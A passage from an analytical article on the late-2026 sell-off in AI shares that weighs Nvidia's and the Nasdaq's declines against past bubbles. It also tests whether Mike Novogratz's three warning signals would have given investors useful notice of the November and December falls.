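| 20 November | −3.7% | −5.3% | Doubts about AI companies' share prices and spending |
| 4 December | −1.5% | −2.4% | Reports of a late Nvidia filing and of weak OpenAI revenue |

The first of these was the S&P 500's worst day since April 2025 (Associated Press, *A brutal sell-off for AI stocks sends Wall Street reeling*, 2026). Voters in the midterm elections had just backed limits on data centres (Stanciuc, *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*, 2026). On 20 November, the day after they began trading, Anthropic's shares dropped 9.1%, and the Nasdaq's losses left it down for the year (Troise and Veiga, *Bruising sell-off in artificial intelligence stocks continued*, 2026). Nvidia fell 14%.

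Between 6 October and 20 November, Nvidia fell 47.5%, the Nasdaq 17.9% and the S&P 500 11.6%, according to Bomey (2026) in *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff*. Nvidia would then have to rise by about 90% to regain its 6 October price.

That same day an investing podcast, The Compound and Friends, released an episode called *The AI Bubble Already Popped with Jenny Harrington and Bryn Talkington*. The title fairly describes Nvidia's share price, which had fallen 47.5%. That is more than the 40% that Greenwood and colleagues count as a crash, although they apply that test to whole industries. Some of the fall also had causes specific to Nvidia, since US lawmakers were asking how its advanced chips had ended up in China. The Nasdaq's loss was much too small to show whether the AI bubble had popped. In 1998 the index fell by about 30% in less than three months, and then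 more than tripled by March 2000.

It is just as hard to tell whether a recovery will last. AI shares rallied for a day and then fell again on 24 November, according to CNA's *Nvidia, Anthropic end sharply lower as AI selloff resumes* (2026). By 1 December they were rising again, and the S&P 500 closed at 7,404. The technology analyst Luke Lango took this as a sign that sellers were "running out of ammunition", as quoted in Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close higher as AI rally extends into December* (2026). Three days later the index was down to 7,297. In 2000 the Nasdaq lost more than a third of its value by late May, rose by about a third by the start of September, and then fell by almost three-quarters.

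### Events that might signal a turn

Mike Novogratz, who runs the cryptocurrency firm Galaxy Digital, called AI the "biggest bubble of our lifetime" in early October and told investors to keep buying. He planned to sell when he saw certain signals. *Billionaire CEO* (Tiarsmith, 2026) lists them as shares and the dollar falling together, a spike in bond yields, and foreigners selling US government bonds. The S&P 500 set a record on the day he spoke, and it had peaked by 6 October.

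By 19 October Tiarsmith counted two of the three signals as triggered, citing inflation of 3.7%, a 6% fall in Nvidia's shares and higher odds of an interest-rate rise. None of these shows that the dollar was falling or that foreigners were selling. Still, an investor who sold that day on Tiarsmith's count would have avoided the worst of November's losses, while one who waited for all three signals might still have held shares then.

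Some signals also arrive too late to be much use. Investors can't see shares and the dollar falling together until shares have already fallen. Other signals give false alarms or fail to warn of a fall. On 4 December the ten-year yield dropped from 5.07% to 5.01% after a weak jobs report, so anyone watching for a spike in yields would have seen nothing wrong. Nvidia lost about 8% that day and CoreWeave 12%, according to Associated Press' *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026).

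More S&P 500 stocks rose than fell that day. Two days earlier, investors were moving out of technology and into health care, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end mixed as rotation continues* (2026). They seemed to be marking down AI companies in particular rather than selling everything to raise cash. Shares of all kinds falling together would be a stronger sign that forced selling had begun.

News about earnings bears most directly on whether AI shares are overpriced. Shares fell on 4 December partly because of a report that OpenAI had fallen behind its own fourth-quarter revenue targets. Oracle, which depends heavily on OpenAI, dropped to its lowest price in more than three years, according to The Straits Times' *Wall Street records sharp drop as Nvidia sparks fresh AI worries* (2026). By the time most investors read the report, the shares had already fallen.
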